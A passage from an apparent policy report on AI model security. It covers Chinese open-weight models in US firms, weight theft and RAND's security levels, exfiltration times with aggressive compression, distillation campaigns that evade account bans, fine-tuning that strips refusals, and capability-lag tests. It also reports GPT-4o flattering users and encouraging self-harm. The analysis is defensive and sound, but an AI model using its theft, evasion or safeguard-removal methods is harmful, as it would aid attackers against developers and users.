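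Either way, the bank can test the model with its own prompts, including the names of the places and customers it serves, and have someone review all code before using it. The 19% rate makes this review necessary even for a bank with no connection to Tibet.

### The House chairs' report

On 20 November 2026, two Republican House committee chairs published a 50-page report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. They drew on hearings, classified briefings, government advisories and information from three companies, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes how those companies used the models.

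| Company | Chinese models | How it used them |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen | About 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and 250,000 summaries of support cases and calls |
| DoorDash | 25 model families, each costing at least $5,000 to run | Various uses; one model could take six months to replace, but most of the others almost no time |
| Anysphere | A base model from Moonshot | The foundation of Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool, Cursor |

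Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States. The chairs accepted that doing so substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China. Their case therefore depends mostly on how the models behave and how hard they would be to replace.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the report cites research showing that some Chinese models write less secure code when a prompt mentions sensitive topics. Much of the other evidence concerns the models' developers. IANS describes a Chinese military tender for a cyber training facility that required DeepSeek's model. In an advisory that the chairs also relied on, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). This evidence gives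 reasons to distrust the companies, but it does not show that a downloaded model harms the business that runs it. IANS and Smalley report no case of a Chinese model leaking data or sabotaging work at Airbnb, DoorDash or Anysphere.

The chairs compare dependence on the models to dependence on network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. American phone companies bought the equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues that models are even harder to trace, because people can adapt and rename them and build them into other products. For example, the public learned that Cursor's Composer 2 used a Chinese model only after an outside developer identified it. However, DoorDash's experience suggests that a company can replace most models far more quickly than equipment on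 thousands of phone masts.

The report makes 12 recommendations. The chairs want the government to support American open-weight models and test Chinese ones systematically. They would bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow exceptions, and from high-risk work in critical infrastructure, which might include parts of a bank. They also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product and where they came from. The Department of Homeland Security had already banned DeepSeek's technology from federal civilian agencies' IT systems in October, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

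### Why companies use the models anyway

Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. Airbnb and DoorDash had told investigators that they had not paid any Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. The House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026) quotes a letter to DoorDash from that July in which the chairs listed competitive capabilities, lower costs and greater customisation as attractions of Chinese AI.

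Nearly 200 Silicon Valley start-ups wrote to the US government in summer 2026 to oppose restrictions on the models, arguing that American developers need access to open models from around the world. People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, called the letter a vote of confidence in Chinese AI in *Why Chinese open-source AI models are indispensable to U.S. tech players* (2026), but the start-ups' argument was about access.

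Whether Chinese models are cheaper depends on which models a company compares. CAISI found in 2025 that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. But a company that wants to download and adapt a model has fewer American options. Bot Mutiny reports that the best American open-weight model came tenth in the ranking the chairs used, behind six Chinese ones.

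Controlling the computers that run a model is a good way to protect data. A bank that runs Qwen on its own computers exposes less data to outsiders than one that sends its customers' questions to an American provider. But the bank still does not know what Qwen learned in training. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies will "ignore security and safety issues" to save money.

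A company can weigh these risks only if it knows which model it is using. A bank that banned Chinese models but let its programmers use Composer 2 could have been relying on one without knowing it.

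## How unpublished weights can be lost

Anyone can download Qwen or Llama, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and sell only the answers. An adversary who wants one of these models can steal the weights, or train their own model on the answers, which doesn't require a break-in.

### Theft compared with publication

Theft releases a model without its developer's consent. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, points out that to run stolen weights, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the plan of how its layers fit together. The computing power cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens at the time, and the thief might work out the architecture from the weights. The stolen copy runs without the developer's filters and monitoring, which remain on the developer's servers.

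| | Publication | Theft |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the weights | Anyone | The thief, and anyone the thief gives or sells them to |
| Who knows | Everyone | Possibly only the thief |
| What the developer can do beforehand | Test the model, and hold it back if it looks dangerous | Guard the weights; the thief chooses the moment |
| What can still be done afterwards | Outsiders can study the model and prepare defences | The developer can close the gap, warn others and look for the stolen model in use |

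Developers cannot recall a model once it has been stolen or published. Theft gives the model to fewer people than publication does, but those people wanted it enough to commit a crime or run a spying operation. Hospitals, universities and small companies get none of the benefits that publication would have brought them. The developer may also not know about the theft, and so may not warn anyone. RAND notes that most intrusions by skilled, persistent groups last for years before anyone discovers them.

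Weights that leak privately can also end up public. RAND knows of one leading model, and possibly a second, whose weights leaked and cannot be recovered. It cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry and listed 38 ways to steal weights, including guessing passwords, bribing employees and breaking in with weapons. It defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) based on the kind of attacker each should stop. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

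| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical measures | Cost to research and other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Two-step login, software updates, access logs | Small, because standard products do most of the work |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on central servers only, guarded data centres, outside security reviews | Researchers cannot keep weights on their own computers |
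| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; several people must approve sensitive access | Fewer people can work with the weights directly |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encrypted processing | Much less convenience and speed; delays while staff review requests |
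| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network except for serving users, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers of defence | Security comes before keeping the service running |

Security measures become much more disruptive at the highest levels. At SL5, an engineer could not plug a laptop into the isolated network even to fix a critical fault. Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Software that allows experiments but blocks copying would ease this conflict by letting more researchers use a model without being able to take it.

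A developer cannot make up for a weakness in one part of its security by spending more on another. Strong passwords do not protect a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server, nor do they stop a bribed employee. This is one reason RAND recommends keeping all copies on a few closely monitored systems.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed judgements about what might work, and nobody has tested them as a standard. RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5 and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

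Several AI companies have promised in published policies to strengthen security for more capable models, and some name the kinds of attacker they aim to stop. A company's claim to meet a particular security level should be read carefully. RAND says that judging whether a real system meets the requirements is difficult and even controversial, and that its lists of measures are a guide, not a complete standard. A useful claim would specify which attackers the company aims to stop, whether they include its own employees, and who outside the company checked.

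### How long it takes to send the weights out

An intruder can copy a stolen password in an instant, but the weights of a leading model may fill a terabyte or more. If the intruder has to send them over the network, the time needed is

t = S/(c·b)

where S is the size of the file, c is the factor by which the thief can compress it, and b is the bandwidth the thief can use without anyone noticing. For one terabyte (10¹² bytes), the formula gives these times at two different speeds:

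| Compression | At 1 megabyte a second | At 10 kilobytes a second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 days | 3.2 years |
| 16-fold | 17 hours | 72 days |
| 100-fold | 2.8 hours | 11.6 days |

The developer has the most control over how fast data can leave the server. A server that sends only text needs little outgoing capacity, so the developer can cap it and investigate anything unusual. Some of RAND's experts considered such caps extremely useful and almost harmless to legitimate work, but others thought they would be ineffective and would severely disrupt it.

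The compression factors come from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, January 2026), which considers a thief who has already broken into the server that runs a model and has to hide the weights in the server's normal traffic. The paper's highest estimates of how much data the thief could hide imply that a text-only model with 1.8 trillion weights would take about 16 years to steal uncompressed and six months with 32-fold compression. If the service also sent each user one image a day, these times would fall to about four months and under four days. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest separating the servers that hold the language model from those that send out images, sound and video.

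A slower theft also gives defenders more chances to notice it. If they have a probability p of catching the thief on any given day, the thief escapes detection for t days with probability (1 − p)ᵗ. With p at 1%, a theft that takes 100 days succeeds about 37% of the time. Compressing the file 16-fold cuts the time to about six days and raises the thief's chance of success to 94%. That second figure is too high, because it leaves out the chance that someone notices the compression, which takes a lot of computing on the victim's machines.

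### What compression does to the stolen model

Companies routinely compress models two- to fourfold to run them more cheaply, but the compressed model has to work immediately. A thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with more training. Brown and colleagues tested this on two small models from Alibaba's Qwen2 family and evaluated the repaired copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%.

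| Model | Bits per weight | Compression | MMLU score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 16 (original) | None | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% |
| 7 billion weights | 16 (original) | None | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2% |
| | 1.52 | 11-fold | 48.5% |

The paper describes the 14-fold result as 16-fold compression. The smaller model lost 1.6 points at that setting, and the repair used about a billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of the original training text. A model with random starting weights scored no better than guessing after the same extra training, so the repaired model's ability must have come from the compressed weights.

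The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 11-fold compression. It got only a twentieth as much repair training, which may explain the difference. Other measurements in the paper suggest that larger models are easier to compress, but the experiment does not show that a thief could shrink a leading model 16-fold and keep nearly all of its ability.

The evidence for 100-fold compression is weaker still. The researchers compressed a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights by up to 160-fold and found that the reconstructed numbers stayed close to the originals, but they did not test whether that model could still answer questions. The 17-hour figure therefore has some experimental support from a very small model, while the 2.8-hour figure is an extrapolation.

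These factors also assume that the developer stores each weight in 16 bits. If the developer has already reduced them to 8 bits, the file is half the size, but the thief can shrink it only 8-fold to reach the same precision. At a megabyte a second, a one-terabyte file of 8-bit weights would take about 35 hours to transfer, compared with 17 for a one-terabyte file of 16-bit weights.

Brown and colleagues also tried some defences. Training a model to resist compression helped by only 3–10%. A more promising defence was a watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that records which server a copy came from and when. It survived ordinary fine-tuning, but the team did not test it against deliberate attempts to remove it. A watermark cannot prevent theft, but it could help a developer prove that a suspicious model is a stolen copy and find where it leaked.

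### Weights in a rented or foreign data centre

Limits on network traffic do not stop someone who can walk up to the machine and remove a drive. In a rented data centre, the people with that access work for another company. The developer can demand guards, locked rooms and searches for unauthorised devices in the contract, but it depends on that company to provide them. An unauthorised device can be as small as a USB cable. RAND mentions a $180 cable that can give an attacker full remote control of the computer it plugs into.

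A foreign data centre adds the risk that the local government will use its legal powers to take the weights. It could order technicians to copy them and forbid the technicians to tell the developer, or seize the building. RAND mostly analyses secret theft by foreign states, but warns that security will be much harder for organisations in countries whose intelligence services use state power within their own borders. Measures that meet SL4 in one country might therefore fall well short of it in another.

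Suppose the developer of the imaginary model Heron wants to serve customers in such a country. If it installs Heron in a local data centre, it has one more copy to protect, and the staff there may be unable to refuse an order. It could protect the weights by keeping them at home and answering over the network, but the customers' questions would then cross the border, and the customers may not trust the developer's government. Cost, electricity supplies and export rules also affect the choice.

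Encrypted processing, which engineers call confidential computing, is meant to let a developer use machines it does not fully trust. It works in four steps:

1. The developer sends the weights to the data centre in encrypted form.
2. The processor there uses a key from its manufacturer to prove that it is genuine and is running the approved software.
3. The developer checks this proof and sends the decryption key to that processor only.
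4. The processor decrypts the weights in a protected area and encrypts anything it writes to memory outside that area.

A technician who copied the outside memory would get only scrambled data. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this protection was an important next step for securing weights, although the technology was not ready for production use in mid-2024. RAND includes it among many measures in SL4.

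Encrypted processing has several weaknesses. The processor still has to decrypt the weights to use them, and its timing, power use and radio emissions can reveal information about what it is doing. The experts disagreed widely about how practical it is to exploit these clues, which is called a side-channel attack. The SL5 measures against such attacks include adding noise and making every answer take the same time, which would tend to slow the model down. An attacker might also find a flaw in the approved software or break open the hardware. A hostile data centre owner is well placed to try, because it can work on the machines undisturbed for months. A government that obtained the chip maker's keys could produce false proofs and receive the decryption key.

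### Copying ability through a model's answers

An adversary who cannot get the weights can still use distillation: sending questions to a strong "teacher" model and training a "student" model on the answers. For example, a company could improve its model's programming by collecting the teacher's fixes for 100,000 software bugs and training its own model to produce similar fixes.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes other uses of the teacher model. The teacher can write out its reasoning step by step, remove errors from training data, or grade the student's attempts. Grading is useful for hard tasks, such as translating a large program into another programming language, where only a capable model can judge the result.

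Distillation trains a new model, the student, to imitate an existing one, the teacher. The student has its own weights and imitates the teacher mainly on the kinds of questions the student's developer asked. Brown and colleagues cite earlier research in which students usually performed significantly worse than their teachers. A thief who copies the teacher's weights gets all of its abilities, including ones nobody has thought to test.

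Distillation also requires different defences from theft of the weights. A cap on outgoing data cannot prevent it, because the answers are what the developer sells. But the developer can close a distiller's accounts halfway through, leaving it with only the answers it has already collected. Distillers respond by spreading their requests over thousands of accounts and several companies. Some customers reach Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud, for instance, and CNAS notes that Amazon promises not to share their questions or answers with the model's developer. This promise protects honest customers' confidentiality, but it may also hide a distillation campaign from Anthropic.

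Companies can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this harder to stop than direct requests. The accounts may belong to real customers, so the developer may have nothing suspicious to detect.

Many companies legitimately distil their own models into smaller versions, and OpenAI offers customers tools for distillation. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, quotes Elon Musk's testimony that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies." Sokhansanj argues that distillation is not "model theft", because the distiller never obtains the weights or source code, and that US copyright, patent and trade secret law fit it poorly. However, a distiller who uses false identities to get around a ban may be breaking US computer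 crime law.

### The September 2026 advisory

The House chairs relied on a US advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, published on 8 September 2026. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of running such campaigns. The NSA is the main US electronic intelligence agency, and CISA is responsible for civilian cybersecurity.

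The agencies say that the companies extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok from late 2024 onwards, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies allegedly hid their identities by using resellers and a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations", and bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. The agencies consider distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

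The advisory alleges that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, and that MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into believing it was a MiniMax product. But its entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot mainly list models and skills, without account records or samples of copied answers that an outsider could check.

Some of the advisory's details are also puzzling. It says that DeepSeek distilled American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But those two models came out in August and September 2025, well after R1's release early that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models or made a mistake. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download.

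In February 2026, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. CNAS says OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity, although Google did not identify the companies responsible. These reports make it likely that large-scale distillation took place. The American companies can see the traffic directly, but they have a commercial interest in restricting Chinese competitors.

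The agencies recommend that developers look for suspicious accounts and share information about them. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful for training. The risk is that a developer could wrongly suspect an honest customer and give it worse answers without telling it.

### The Chinese replies

China's foreign ministry called the claims "unfounded accusations or smears", according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to Chan's request for comment. The commerce ministry said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and it threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and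 Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The ministry is right that distillation is common, but this does not rebut the allegation of fake accounts.

A Moonshot employee had already answered a similar accusation from the White House in July. Fable 5 became public on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July, so he joked that Moonshot must have trained a leading model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes researchers who objected to the lack of evidence. The dates are a good argument against Fable 5 accounting for most of K3's ability, but they do not rule out a final round of fine-tuning on Fable 5's answers, because distillers can react very quickly to a new model. CNAS reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

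Some American companies also resisted a crackdown. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face signed a letter in July asking policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised access to data. These companies have their own interests, since Nvidia sells chips to model developers and Meta publishes open-weight models.

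### How much ability the students gain

CNAS argues that the scale of the campaigns shows their value, because competitive companies would not put so much effort into something that did not work. It cites an estimate by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that Anthropic's 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. DeepSeek's R1 used an estimated 6.4 billion tokens for the stage of training in which a model imitates good answers. Even a third of Lambert's total would be about 8 to 21 times that amount, though CNAS says it would be orders of magnitude more.

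Sokhansanj puts the number of exchanges at about 13 million for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and only 150,000 for DeepSeek. If DeepSeek's exchanges were of average length, they contained roughly 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's dataset for that one stage. Yet DeepSeek's models are among the best in China, which suggests that the number of exchanges is a poor guide to a model's quality. However, DeepSeek may have used other American models, or accounts that Anthropic never detected.

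In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, written before the advisory, Lambert says that distillation contributed at most "to a relatively small degree" and that Chinese companies are very good at building models themselves. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* cites Chinese researchers' own work as evidence that Chinese models learned from Western ones. Both claims could be true, since a company can distil a rival's model and gain only a little from it.

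Testing the effect of distillation directly would mean training the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS explains that outsiders have neither the Chinese companies' starting models nor their data, and that a realistic test would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models is also inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than in abstract puzzles, which could result from distillation or from a decision to concentrate on skills that customers pay for.

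The agencies' claim that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy therefore goes beyond the public evidence. Distillation more likely saves the companies time and money on particular skills, by an amount that nobody outside them can measure. Closing fraudulent accounts would remove only part of this benefit. CNAS notes that once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model, others can freely distil the result. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to serve as teachers, so a developer may not need access to Claude or GPT.

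## What publishing the weights gives an adversary

When a developer publishes the weights, an adversary gets the model itself instead of the imitation that distillation produces. How much this helps depends on the adversary's computers and skills, and on how good the model is.

### Five things that change

Zhang lists five differences between published weights and a model that people use through a company's service. Once the weights are published, more people can get the model, they can modify it more freely, and they can run it on their own machines. The developer can no longer monitor how they use it or take it back.

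*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two of OpenAI's models. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update had made GPT-4o flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

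The five changes reinforce one another. Someone who wants a closed model's help with a cyberattack has to get past its safeguards each time, and every attempt leaves a record that could get the account closed. With downloaded weights, the same person can experiment for months unseen. A developer can publish filters alongside the weights, but users need not run them.

### Who can run the largest models

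The best open-weight models are too big for an ordinary computer. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 753 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, they take up 753 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 AI chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would need six of them. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), and would need about 20 of these chips at one byte per weight, or 10 at half a byte. GLM-5.3 uses only 40 billion of its weights for each token, which makes it faster, but the rest must stay in memory because the next token may need them.

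A state can afford these machines. It gains most from private use and free modification, because it can train the model further on secret data, using its own experts and data centre. Wider access matters less to a state that can build or steal a similar model, but could matter a great deal to one that cannot.

A criminal group probably benefits most from the lack of monitoring. It no longer needs fake accounts that a developer can close mid-operation. It can rent suitable machines, although the company that owns them may keep payment records or respond to a police request.

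A lone individual can download the same file but probably can't run it at home. They can pay an inference provider a small amount to run the model, but the provider can then see their questions. The hardware therefore limits private use much more than it limits access. For complete privacy, the individual has to choose a smaller, weaker model or wait for suitable hardware to become cheaper, which they can do because nobody can recall the file.

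Individuals also benefit from other people's work. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the result for ordinary users. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Tse and colleagues, who include Z.ai staff, still expect well-resourced groups to pose most of the danger from the largest models, because running and modifying them takes a lot of computing power and expertise.

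### Why further training undoes refusals

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict huge amounts of text. A later, much shorter stage rewards it for refusing dangerous requests. This changes how the model responds to a question about, say, breaking into a network, but leaves most of its knowledge of networks in the weights.

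Fine-tuning on examples that reward answering can push a model back from refusing towards answering. This training can be very short because the model does not have to learn the subject from scratch. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a few harmful examples were enough to suppress refusals. Other methods skip the training and directly edit the parts of the model that produce refusals.

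Safeguards can also weaken by accident. A model fine-tuned on harmless documents may refuse fewer dangerous requests than before, because nothing in the new training rewarded it for refusing.

### What tamper-resistant safeguards withstand

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that resist this kind of removal. Removing a good one would either take a great deal of resources or damage the model so badly that it would be useless to an adversary.

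Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, including harmless fine-tuning that might weaken safeguards by accident. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened. For each combination of model and tampering method, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. Without this limit, they might have counted models that agreed to everything but were too damaged to be useful.

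Every model failed against at least one method. The team scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how fully, specifically and convincingly the model responded, and each model's worst result was above 0.74. A convincing answer can still be wrong, so the score is a better measure of lost refusals than of real danger. Most of the models were also small, with 8 billion weights or fewer.

Casper and colleagues compare defences by the number of fine-tuning steps (small adjustments to the weights) they withstand. Dozens of steps are enough to undo the standard methods for making a model refuse requests or forget dangerous knowledge. The best defences withstand several hundred steps when outsiders attack them, although their inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. One reason is that inventors tend to prepare for a narrow range of attacks.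 Defences that last longer usually reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency.

Even a defence that withstood thousands of training steps might delay an adversary only briefly. Casper and colleagues estimate that running that many steps could take minutes and cost tens of dollars, though collecting suitable training data might take longer.

A sturdier approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. An adversary then has to teach the model the subject instead of just removing its refusals. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training and greatly reduced the model's knowledge of dangerous biology. But the model could still answer questions about a relevant textbook or scientific paper when someone gave it one. Filtering is also harder to apply to hacking,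 because defending networks takes much of the same knowledge as attacking them.

These defences would probably do more to stop a lone individual than a state. A state's own experts could supply the missing knowledge, while an individual may have wanted the model because they lacked it.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss in 2025

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good training software and at least a million dollars for computing. This adversary could not build a similar model from scratch but could train gpt-oss much further.

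The test used gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models that OpenAI was about to release, and had three parts:

1. The researchers rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell almost to zero, and its general abilities stayed intact.
2. They trained a version on biology, with access to a web browser.
3. They trained another version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles that require breaking into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

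OpenAI compared the results with o3, its own closed model. The biology version beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge but did worse on OpenAI's other biology tests. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, it performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than a DeepSeek model with a browser.

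The version of gpt-oss trained for hacking improved only slightly, and o3 still did better. Without hints, every model failed all five simulated networks. Wallace and colleagues attribute these results to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early, which extra hacking practice did little to fix. They estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles.

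OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains how these results supported the company's decision to publish the weights. OpenAI asked whether an adversary could train the model to reach "High" capability, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help to create a known threat. An internal safety group concluded that an adversary could not. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models, and found that another open-weight model already scored about as well on most tests.

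The first conclusion rests on a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. It might not hold for an adversary with better data or tools than OpenAI used. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their software simple. The comparison for the second question probably overstates how much releasing gpt-oss would add, because the researchers fine-tuned it but not its rivals.

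The second question is about marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what adversaries could already do. If ten releases each improved on the last by 5%, abilities would rise by 63% altogether, although no single release would look like a big step. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and advise developers to consider the absolute level of risk too. They also found that halving the amount of biology text in part of the training data had no clear effect on the model's biological abilities, so a filter has to remove enough of the right material to work.

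The test set a useful precedent, but few developers followed it. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. The results are weak evidence about the open-weight models of late 2026, which are much better at hacking.

### How AISI measures capability lag

Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching an ability and an open-weight model matching it. To measure it, evaluators give both kinds of model the same tests, find the closed model whose results are closest to the open one's, and compare their release dates. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the lag in cyberattack skills was four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. It published the results in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on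 Cyber?*

One set of tests had 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. AISI rated 18 tasks as suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

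AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a complete attack on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps, then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models, so it lagged behind the best ones by more than seven months on long attacks.

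A small difference in reliability can have a large effect over a long attack. Suppose a model must complete 32 steps in a row without retrying any. If it succeeds at each step 99% of the time, it finishes about 72% of attacks. At 95% per step, it finishes about 19%. Real models can retry, and some steps are much harder than others, but this compounding helps explain why an open-weight model can look close to a rival on short tasks and fall behind on long ones. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked a particular hacking skill or because it lost track of the plan.

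AISI considers the result on long attacks weaker evidence, because it has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. These networks also had no security staff trying to stop the attack. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

Safeguards had little effect. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but answered after a few more attempts. The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, an attack using 100 million tokens would cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

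AISI treats the lag as preparation time. Defenders who can use the best closed models have a few months to find and fix weaknesses before adversaries can get similar abilities without the same safeguards.

### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

The American institute CAISI reached a similar estimate. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The model's hacking abilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and its overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

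The size of the gap varied greatly between tests.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| Capture-the-flag challenges (CTF-Archive) | 39.3% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| Building attacks on browser software (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 40.7% | 57.2% |

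GLM-5.2 nearly matched the closed models on the science questions, where all three scored close to the maximum. It was much further behind on PortBench, a private test that developers could not have included in their training data. An open-weight model can therefore seem to have caught up if evaluators rely on old, public tests.

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 with its safeguards intact. The model refused most openly malicious requests, even when CAISI used a public jailbreak. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack but stated no malicious purpose. An adversary might therefore get a good deal of help without removing any safeguards.

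For the capability tests, CAISI switched off the extra filters that American companies put around their models. This is a fair way to compare ability, but the public gets those models with the filters on. An adversary may therefore find an open-weight model more useful than a more capable closed one that blocks the request. The lag shows when adversaries can get a certain level of ability without these restrictions.

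### Why two hacking tests disagreed about GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and delayed publishing the weights for two weeks of safety testing. The results of its own tests of the model's hacking abilities varied widely, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

| Model | CyberGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 54.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 76.5% |

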